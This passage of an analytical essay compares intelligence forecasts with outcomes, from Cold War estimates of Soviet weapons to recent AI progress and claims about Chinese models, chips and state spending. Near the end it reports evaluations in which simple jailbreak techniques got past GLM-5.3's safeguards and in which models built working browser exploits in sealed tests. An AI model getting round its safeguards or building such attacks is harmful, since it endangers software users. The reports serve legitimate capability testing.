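Steury (2005) observes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that the agency's projections became more precise and less accurate as its analysis went on. In October 1946, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date, and its memorandum that month, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, called mid-1950 only "remotely possible".

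The analysts had little direct information from inside the Soviet Union, so they based their estimate on the pace of the American project. In June 1947 they believed that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, a stage the Americans had reached in December 1942. The Americans had tested a bomb 31 months after that, so the analysts added 31 months to June 1947 and got January 1950. They called this date the "absolute lower limit", but the Soviets tested a bomb more than four months before it.

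The American timetable was nearly right for the Soviet program. The first Soviet reactor started in December 1946, and the bomb followed 32 months later. The worst-case calculation failed because the analysts counted from a date six months too late. Steury, however, thinks the timetable was a bad guide, because Soviet scientists had the help of captured German specialists and stolen American secrets, and the great advantage of knowing that a bomb would work.

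The much larger error in the "most probable" date came from uranium. The United States and Britain controlled most of the world's known rich ore, and prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had only poor deposits. Western analysts also trusted their export controls to hold the Soviets back, as many people later did with Chinese AI until DeepSeek surprised them in 2025. Nobody in the West had seen the uranium mines the Soviets were already working in the Urals, so the estimate left them out.

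The analysts had evidence that the uranium figures were wrong. A chemical engineer at a plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The whole United States made three to five tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure helped to separate uranium metal from ore, nobody knew of another use for so much of it, and shipping papers showed some of it going to a Soviet uranium plant. The analysts concluded that the Soviets seemed to be building two large plutonium reactors, but then reasoned that the Soviets lacked the ore for such a project and kept the geologists' figure. By the summer of 1949, the analysts also had signs of a finished plant for extracting plutonium. One of their explanations was that the Soviets had built it before they had anything to extract, as the Americans had done during the war.

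Some of this was an honest mistake. The office had warned in 1946 that its projections were "educated guesswork", and it had a report that Soviet leaders were unhappy with the project's progress in 1947. But the calcium figures came from a well-placed source, and wartime aerial photographs supported them. The analysts held these figures to a stricter standard than the prewar surveys. This is the double standard Kaufmann describes, applied in favor of the reassuring conclusion, and it makes the estimate a case of threat deflation.

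According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, the office was also so preoccupied with Soviet intentions in general that nuclear work became marginal. Steury counts about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb. On its main subject, Soviet intentions, the office correctly judged that Moscow was unlikely to attack the West.

### Soviet missiles after the missile gap

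By September 1961 satellite photographs had dispelled fears of a missile gap, and the agencies' forecast for 1963 turned out to be about right. Later forecasts were too low. Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND, published a comparison of forecasts and outcomes in 1974. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski 2009) reprints the fuller 1976 version. Wohlstetter wanted to test the common belief among arms control supporters that the United States habitually overestimated Soviet forces and so drove an arms race against itself.

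Wohlstetter collected the long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers that defence secretaries gave Congress from 1962 to 1972. He could check 51 of them, each with a low and a high figure. The low figure never exceeded the number the Soviets deployed. The midpoint exceeded it twice, and even the high figure reached it only nine times.

Critics replied that the forecasts had improved over time. The arms control scholar Michael Nacht compared the predicted and actual totals of missiles, and the ratio between them did improve. Wohlstetter showed why it would have done so even if the forecasters had learned nothing. Suppose a rival starts with no missiles and adds 100 every year, while a forecaster always predicts an increase of ten. The forecast is 90 missiles too low every year. In the first year it is 10 per cent of the true total. By the tenth year the forecaster is adding ten to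 the 900 missiles already counted, so the forecast of 910 is 91 per cent of the true total of 1,000.

Wohlstetter therefore compared forecast and actual numbers only for missile silos that the Soviets had not yet begun when each forecast was made. The forecasts averaged about a third of the number the Soviets went on to build, and that proportion fell by about eight percentage points a year.

Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone objected that Wohlstetter was attacking a straw man, because no analyst thought the United States *invariably* overestimated. Wohlstetter replied by quoting Stone's own statement that the Defense Department "invariably exaggerates the Soviet threat". That was a fair reply to Stone, and the numbers also count against the milder claim that officials usually overestimated.

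The study has limits. It starts in 1962, just after the missile gap, and an earlier start would have added several large overestimates. Wohlstetter pointed out that during the missile gap the agencies also underestimated Soviet medium-range missiles, which threatened Europe, by roughly as many as they overestimated long-range ones. The errors in the 51 forecasts are not independent, since one wrong belief about Soviet plans could lower every forecast for a decade. The forecasts also cover only the number of weapons, which leaves open whether officials overestimated their quality.

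The Air Force's forecasts count against another possible objection, that defence secretaries picked low figures to hold down spending. Robert McNamara, who held the post for most of the 1960s, did use the missile gap as an argument against the armed services' budget requests. But Wohlstetter found that the Air Force's own forecasts, which had been too high in the early 1960s, came down until they matched the other agencies' in 1967, when both were too low. The Air Force still had missiles to buy, so its budget can't explain the change.

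Overcorrection partly explains why forecasts of Soviet missile strength were too low. In January 1964 McNamara reminded Congress that the intelligence agencies had consistently overestimated that strength, and asked it to consider the latest estimates with this in mind. The midpoint of the new forecast for 1967 was 120 silos too low. But as Wohlstetter conceded, embarrassment about an old error does less to explain why the forecasts kept getting worse while new silos appeared in the photographs.

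Wohlstetter's other explanation was that Americans projected their own strategy onto the Soviets. Many American strategists thought a couple of hundred missiles aimed at cities were enough to deter an attack, so they assumed Moscow wanted no more than that. When the Soviets built more, the strategists decided that Moscow only wanted to match the American total, which the Soviets then passed. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) blames the same habit for the overestimate known as the bomber gap, when analysts assumed that the Soviets would build a large bomber fleet because the Americans had. Mirror-imaging can therefore make estimates too low or too high, so an analyst can't correct for it by raising or lowering all of them.

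Wohlstetter warned against swinging "from understatement to the opposite extreme". Team B wrote its alarming report the same year. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) reports that intelligence projections then gave the Soviets as many as 14,000 warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles by the mid-1980s, but they ended up with fewer than half that many. James Schlesinger, a future defence secretary, had noticed this pattern as early as 1968, when he complained that American images of the Soviets had swung from "commie rats who only understand force" to enthusiastic partners in détente (Balzer, 2024).

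### Iraq before 1991

Iraq hid its nuclear programme partly by using an old method. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors discovered that Iraq had been building calutrons, large electromagnetic machines that the Americans had used to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and then given up as inefficient. Few Western analysts expected anyone to choose a technique that their own countries had abandoned. International inspectors who visited Iraq before the war checked only the material and sites that Iraq declared, and found nothing wrong.

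Iraq's nuclear programme was far larger than almost anyone outside the country had thought. American planners began the air war with two nuclear sites on their target list, and inspectors later found more than 20. Before the war, many estimates put an Iraqi bomb five to ten years away, while estimates made afterwards often put it at one to three. Those later figures depended on guesses about how soon the machinery would work properly, because Iraq had enriched only tiny amounts of uranium, none of it to weapons grade. It had reached the second step of the capability ladder and only the beginning of the third.

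Iraq also denied for four years that it had made biological weapons. In July 1995 it admitted producing them, and it disclosed much more after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August. Analysts concluded that Iraqi denials were worthless and that a failure to find weapons proved little. Both conclusions fitted the evidence from the early 1990s, but they contributed to the overestimate of 2002, when Iraq really had given up the weapons it denied having. Lord Butler's review found that overreaction to earlier errors had influenced the British assessments.

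### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then expanded its programme, much of it through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected it existed but had little idea of its size until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain.

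One strong hint of the Soviet biological weapons programme came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons, considered the Soviet explanation plausible. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson's team then showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the plant. Meselson had no financial interest in his original judgement, and he corrected it once he could collect evidence in Sverdlovsk.

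An exaggerated accusation may have made the true one easier to dismiss. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviets of supplying a poison called "yellow rain" for use in Southeast Asia. Meselson and others found that the samples were mostly bee droppings.

Biological weapons are also hard to detect, because a plant that makes them can look like a vaccine factory. Many American officials had decided that such weapons had little military value before the United States gave up its own, so it was natural to assume that Soviet leaders agreed.

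### How forecasts of AI turned out

The common mistake in AI forecasting has been to expect too little progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, but their forecasts were still too low. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that listeners should have taken their "six months" to mean six to 18 months.

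| Subject and forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems (Todd) | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
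| Share of work tasks done with AI help (most forecasters) | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open maths problem (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic about FrontierMath than most of the forecasters, so their forecasts typically missed by more than the one in the table. Todd had given a 7 per cent chance of success on open maths problems by the end of 2027.

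Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and had some reason to notice those that were too low, having argued publicly in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. But the list includes Todd's own failures, and many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members answer set questions before anyone knows the outcome. That makes it harder to select only the embarrassing ones. The panel's organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, found the same error in an older set of forecasts. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress on three earlier tests, including MATH, a set of competition problems.

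Like Wohlstetter's 51, these misses are not independent. Progress had sped up in 2024, and forecasters in early 2025 could not tell whether the faster pace would last. Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was reasonable given the uncertainty but made several forecasts too low at once.

Todd also admits misreading test scores. Raw percentages made a fast change look small, as the missile forecasters' running totals had. Todd now treats a rise from 2 to 4 per cent as equal to a rise from 10 to 20 per cent, because both double the score.

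Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Company leaders' predictions came closest, which is awkward for critics of hype because those leaders had the most to gain from optimism. But unlike outsiders, they could see models before release and knew how much computing power they had ordered.

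### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has missed in both directions. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. Many readers took this as a prediction that it would probably happen by then. The group later explained that 2027 was its single most likely year but that its median dates were somewhat later, which means it thought the event would probably come after 2027.

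Progress at first ran behind the AI 2027 scenario. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate Lifland and Kokotajlo raised to about 75 per cent in July. The AI Futures Project was nevertheless moving its dates earlier, and its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed.

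In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) substantially revised forecasts they had made less than three months earlier. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in their most aggressive model, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4 per cent. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress.

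It was right to change the forecast, because a model that gives a 4 per cent chance to something that then seems to have happened needs fixing. McNamara's forecasters, by contrast, kept predicting a slowdown despite years of contrary evidence. The size of the revision is more open to question. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to three times the historical rate, and the estimate covers only one company. Some of the group's other methods rely on AI companies' reports of their own productivity, which Lifland and colleagues say may be too optimistic. They also published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors.

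Other well-known people also moved their dates forward in November, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many were reacting to the same METR report. Their agreement therefore adds less evidence than the same number of independent revisions would. Mowshowitz also lists many sceptics.

### Why one panel says 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates for broad automation. Its panel answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026, six months before the AI Futures Project's revision, and the two groups forecast different events.

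| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Most panellists agree that a commercial AI beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all tasks in every mainly non-physical job, for at most five times the cost | It happens before 2100 | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047 (medians) |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

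The panel's date assumes that the event will happen before 2100, so it is earlier than an unconditional estimate would be. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that the event would happen before 2100. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of it happening by 2050 at 80 per cent of 50 per cent, or 40 per cent, and would not reach even odds until the late 2050s.

Some of the gap between the two forecasts comes from wording. The panel's question requires a product on sale, a limit on its cost, and agreement among the panellists, any of which could put the date later than the technology's arrival. But the AI Futures Project's event requires more skill, because AI is compared with the best experts. The wording therefore can't account for most of a gap of 20 years or more, and the two groups disagree about how fast AI will improve.

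The panel's short-term answers give some reason to think its long-term dates are too late. The panel forecast the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert, that AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3 hours among the public. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos, which passed the public's year-end forecast and nearly reached the experts' with more than seven months left.

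That is a reason to move the 2050 date earlier, but nobody knows by how much. A model can improve quickly at software tasks and still be unable to do some part of an accountant's or a lawyer's job. It will also be decades before anyone can tell whether the panel's dates were wrong, whereas the AI Futures Project will know by the end of 2027 whether its main forecast was.

### Too low about the models, too high about the attackers

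The record of AI forecasts is compatible with the exaggerated reports of AI attacks because the two concern different steps of the capability ladder. A FrontierMath score measures what a model can do in tests, the third step. The withdrawn MIT paper's claim that AI was behind 80 per cent of ransomware attacks was about use against real targets, the fourth. Forecasts of employment and economic output, which were about right, concern effects, the fifth. A model can improve faster than anyone expected while most criminals keep using stolen passwords because they still work.

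The same person can underestimate what AI models will soon be able to do and overstate what attackers are known to be doing with them, as Gary Marcus did. Todd recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's rapid progress on open maths problems. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". He also suggested, without evidence, that AI agents may have helped to attack French supermarkets.

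Critics of exaggeration make a mistake when they turn a sound objection about present use into a forecast. Kevin Beaumont's objection to the MIT paper concerned evidence from 2024 and gave no reason to expect that gangs would still be working without AI two years later.

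## How far do claims about China's AI match what has been measured?

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, and since 2025 American testers have repeatedly given them the same tests as American models. The testers have usually found the Chinese models further behind than the developers or the headlines suggested, but still only months behind. Claims about chips, government money and weapons are harder to check, because outsiders have to rely on satellite images, tenders and published plans.

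### Who gains from which estimate

Most people who speak publicly about China's position in AI want something from Washington or Beijing. Here are four statements by American companies, each with the policy the speaker was arguing for at the time.

| Speaker | Statement | Policy wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, January 2025 | DeepSeek had come close to American models 7 to 10 months older | Stronger controls on chip exports |
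| OpenAI, March 2025 | America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing" | Relief from state AI laws, and freedom to train on copyrighted work |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia, April 2025 | "China is right behind us" | Looser export rules |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia, November 2025 | "China is going to win the AI race" | Looser export rules and less regulation at home |

Huang softened the last of these within hours, saying China was "nanoseconds behind". Nvidia makes most of the world's AI chips and argues that export controls only push Chinese customers towards its rival Huawei, which then improves faster.

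The three companies agreed that China was close but drew incompatible conclusions. Nvidia concluded that the controls had failed, Anthropic that they needed tightening, and OpenAI that American rules were the problem. Anthropic gave the least alarming account, which makes sense because the case for controls depends on their doing some good.

In April 2025 Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in false baby bumps and packed graphics cards alongside live lobsters. Nvidia called these "tall tales". Customs officers had reported both cases, but they had found ordinary processors and old graphics cards, which are no use for training a leading model. Better evidence of AI chip smuggling came that December, when American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's advanced chips.

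Chinese developers need customers and investors. Z.ai, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. By mid-July its market value had risen from $7 billion to $65 billion, on revenue of $105 million the year before, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai was also planning a second listing in Shanghai. Good test scores matter a lot to a company valued so highly relative to its revenue.

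CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's main tester of AI models. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls and so has an interest in the results. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Three months earlier, David Sacks, the White House adviser who favoured selling more chips abroad, had said China was perhaps three to six months behind.

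Still, CAISI also publishes results that don't support Lutnick's position. In 2025 it found that an American model could do the same work as DeepSeek's best model at 35 per cent lower cost. CAISI (2026) repeated the comparison with a newer DeepSeek model, which was cheaper than the American one on five of seven tests.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. A week earlier DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, had released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's US App Store chart. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and newspapers reported that it had cost less than $6 million, while American companies were spending billions.

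The figure came from DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3, the model on which it built R1. DeepSeek multiplied the 2.788 million chip-hours used to train V3 by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The report said that this total left out earlier research and experiments. The total also left out salaries, the price of the chips, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, a cost DeepSeek later put at $294,000.

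An outside estimate suggests that the reported training time for V3 was physically possible. Epoch AI estimates that the training took about 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Spread over 2.788 million chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, roughly a third of the chip's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which well-run training often achieves. Epoch AI's more speculative estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model of the same year, is eight times as many operations, and Amodei said Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. On a like-for-like comparison, then, V3 was cheaper, but only by a factor of perhaps five or ten.

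The alarmed investors wrongly compared the rental cost of one training run with the entire budgets of American companies, and wrongly concluded that the world would need fewer chips. Additions to the world's AI computing capacity have instead grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

The people who dismissed DeepSeek did no better. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, said its $5 million figure for one training run of V3 was bogus. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sold training data to American developers, said his understanding was that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which it couldn't talk about because of the export controls. DeepSeek probably did own far more chips than it used for V3, but that doesn't make the $5 million figure false. Anyone could also download the model and see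 that it worked, whatever it had cost.

Amodei's account has held up best, although he had as clear an interest as anybody. The research firm SemiAnalysis later combined four benchmarks from that period and gave V3 a score of 94.1, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was seven months older. By another measure, R1 was 130 days behind. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, 130 days before R1, on September 12, 2024.

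*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap between open-weight and closed models was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and then widened, so anyone who extrapolated from the trend at that time expected China to catch up too soon. In September CAISI found that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best. But R1 was not a fluke. By December CAISI was reporting "growing depth" in China's industry, because a different company, Moonshot, had made the country's strongest model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

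### Two months behind, or eight?

DeepSeek released its next flagship model, V4 Pro, in April 2026. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. CAISI ran its own tests and put V4 level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

CAISI's method comes from school examinations, where marks depend on both the pupil's ability and the paper's difficulty. It assumes that a model of ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. This probability is 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty and close to 100 per cent when ability is much greater. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that V4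 solves half the time.

DeepSeek hadn't made up its scores, and CAISI reproduced one of them to check that it was running the model properly. The difference came from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, V4 got 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 got 96. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 got 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 got 78. When every good model scores 90 or above, a test can show little difference between them. Public questions can also end up in a model's training data, and developers can practise on them. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, which protects it against the charge of picking ones that Chinese models would fail.

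That June, Z.ai placed the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 model between that of two versions of Anthropic's Claude, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. On one set of school mathematics problems, however, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 per cent, slightly above Claude Mythos Preview's 95.0.

Published lags run from about two months to nearly a year, and most of them are defensible.

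| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own data, in CAISI | V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 2 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026, hacking only | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
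| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

Part of the spread comes from comparing different groups. "Chinese" and "open-weight" overlap but aren't the same. Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, and Amazon has released an American open-weight model, Ergo. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This doesn't show that China nearly halved its seven-month lag, because the two averages cover different periods and different models.

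The size of the lag also depends on how it is defined, because the best available score jumps when a company releases a new model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to measure it. Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January, a new one scores 130 in May, and a Chinese model scores 110 in September. The Chinese model is at most eight months behind, because it has beaten the January model, and at least four months behind, because it hasn't reached the May model. A straight line between the two American scores reaches 110 in mid-February, which gives a lag of just under seven months. The writer prefers a fitted line, which seems right because the other two methods make the answer depend on release dates.

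Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses the rule that gives four months in this example. He counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored as high. By this rule, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind on that date, so the leading Chinese open-weight model was about three months ahead of the leading American one. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

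In June, Dborin extended the trend in one popular index and projected, in *Prediction*, that open-weight models would catch up with closed ones on December 3. Dborin also tried 18 separate benchmarks, on which the lag was constant, and that result proved the better predictor.

People who want open models to succeed tend to describe a small gap as no gap. Mozilla builds open software and campaigns for it, and its *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has the heading "Open models caught up" near its own estimate that they lag by about 4.4 months. According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the story that China will certainly catch up spreads more widely than the more complicated truth because it is simple.

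### Claims about Chinese hacking models

Hacking tests have produced the sharpest swings between alarm and reassurance. In June 2026 a widely copied news story, *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), reported that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Mythos in "some bug-finding scenarios", but its headline omitted that qualification. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent and Mythos at 57.

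Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on July 16. Within days analysts were saying that it could narrow the gap with America in "weeks", according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). On July 23 American and British government testers published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench. It never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any code on the victim's machine, while the best American models managed it on about 20 of the 41 flaws. The next headline, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), accurately reflected these results.

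It could also reassure people too much. K3 completed The Last Ones, the weakly defended network from the Mythos tests, in one of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos in April. K3, whose weights Moonshot was about to release publicly, could therefore sometimes do what had alarmed people just over three months earlier.

In August, Z.ai said that its model GLM-5.3 beat leading American models on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real software, and had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) noted that the model did worse than Western models on other security tests.

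Anthropic, an American company, then agreed that GLM-5.3 was dangerous. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for the company that models like Mythos "have now arrived" in other hands. In their tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts but didn't work on Claude. This result could help Anthropic market Claude, and it supports the company's decision to hold Mythos back.

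Testers with less to gain reached similar findings about the capability. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model, working without human help in a sealed test, used the fixes to build attacks on six recent versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. It failed against Chrome. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports a test by the security firm Irregular, which also works for American developers. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result yet for an open model but behind the leaders. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six or seven months earlier. Anthropic was therefore right that the ability had spread, and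 Z.ai's claim to have overtaken the Americans holds for one test.

### Counting Huawei's chips

Nobody can download a chip factory, and estimates of Huawei's output have varied much more than estimates of Chinese models.

| Source | Year covered | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Kessler, US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 2025 | At most 200,000 AI chips |
| Industry sources, in Bloomberg, September 2025 | 2026 | About 600,000 of its leading chip, the 910C, roughly twice the 2025 figure |
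| White House officials, in Bloomberg, December 2025 | 2026 | A few million of the 910C |

Kessler told Congress that the controls were working, but warned it not to take too much comfort from the number. The December figure helped explain why President Trump had just allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, because there was less to lose from the sales if Huawei could already supply the country. The official estimate had risen at least tenfold in six months, which suited the new policy. Some of the rise is real, because the two figures cover different years and output was growing, but the industry's figures suggest that output was roughly doubling, which leaves most of the rise unexplained.

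Honest counts of Huawei's 910C chips can differ by a factor of two, because each chip contains two processors and some people count the processors. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that Huawei had also obtained more than two million processors made by TSMC in Taiwan before the United States stopped it. Chips that Huawei assembled from that stock are weak evidence of what Chinese factories can make.

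Total computing power is a better measure than the number of chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the number of chips by their speed and find that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to improve a great deal by 2030 but not to catch up. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that in September Huawei shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home. For now, this counts against Nvidia's warning that Huawei was about to take over foreign markets.

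Satellite images can help assess data centers, as they did missile sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a campus in Inner Mongolia that is one of China's largest AI sites, with up to 286 megawatts for its computers. They estimate that it has about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest American site. Satellite images can show cooling equipment and power lines, but not which chips are inside or how busy they are.

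Chinese models are only months behind, even though Huawei is much further behind, partly because Chinese companies don't depend on Huawei. They have bought Nvidia chips legally and illegally, and they rent computers abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports an estimate that foreign clouds give China the equivalent of a million H100 chips this year and will give it 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast depends on Chinese customers keeping their access, which Washington can restrict. Bogaart and colleagues find that about 10 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China and 72 per cent to the United States, but these shares are based on where chips are located, so China's excludes the chips it rents abroad. Chinese developers can also copy published methods, which usually costs less than developing new ones. Chip counts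 are therefore a poor guide to how good this year's models are, though they may be a better guide to how many people can use them.

### What the Chinese state spends

In July 2018 Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, the US Air Force's intelligence chief, said that China's spending on AI systems would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. Others repeated figures in the tens of billions as if they were government budgets. In 2019 Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined Chinese budget documents and funding programmes. Their *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* estimated that the government spent between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion on AI research and development in 2018, about as much as the US government planned to spend. They had only low to moderate confidence in the range, but more confidence that the true figure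 wasn't tens of billions.

People still cite this estimate, and it is now history. Later ones cover other kinds of money.

| Source | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Acharya and Arnold, 2019 | Government research and development, 2018 | $2.0–8.4 billion |
| Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024 | Government venture funds' investments in AI firms, 2000–2023 | $184 billion |
| Bank of America, 2025 | Government capital spending on AI, 2025 | Up to $56 billion |
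| Hart, 2026 | Planned investment in computing, over five years | $532 billion |

The last figure is the weakest. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, ties it to an industry ministry target for computing capacity. The figure works out at about $106 billion a year, 13 to 53 times the 2019 estimate for research. Government support has surely grown, but most of that ratio comes from comparing planned spending on data centres with past spending on research.

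The target is also hard to interpret, because exaflop figures can't be meaningfully compared without knowing the precision behind each. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second, and chips do many more calculations when each one is less precise. Shilov reports that Huawei's new cluster of 15,488 chips reaches 120 exaflops. That is nearly 8 quadrillion calculations a second per chip, which Huawei's hardware can reach only at very low precision.

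### What Chinese officers complain about

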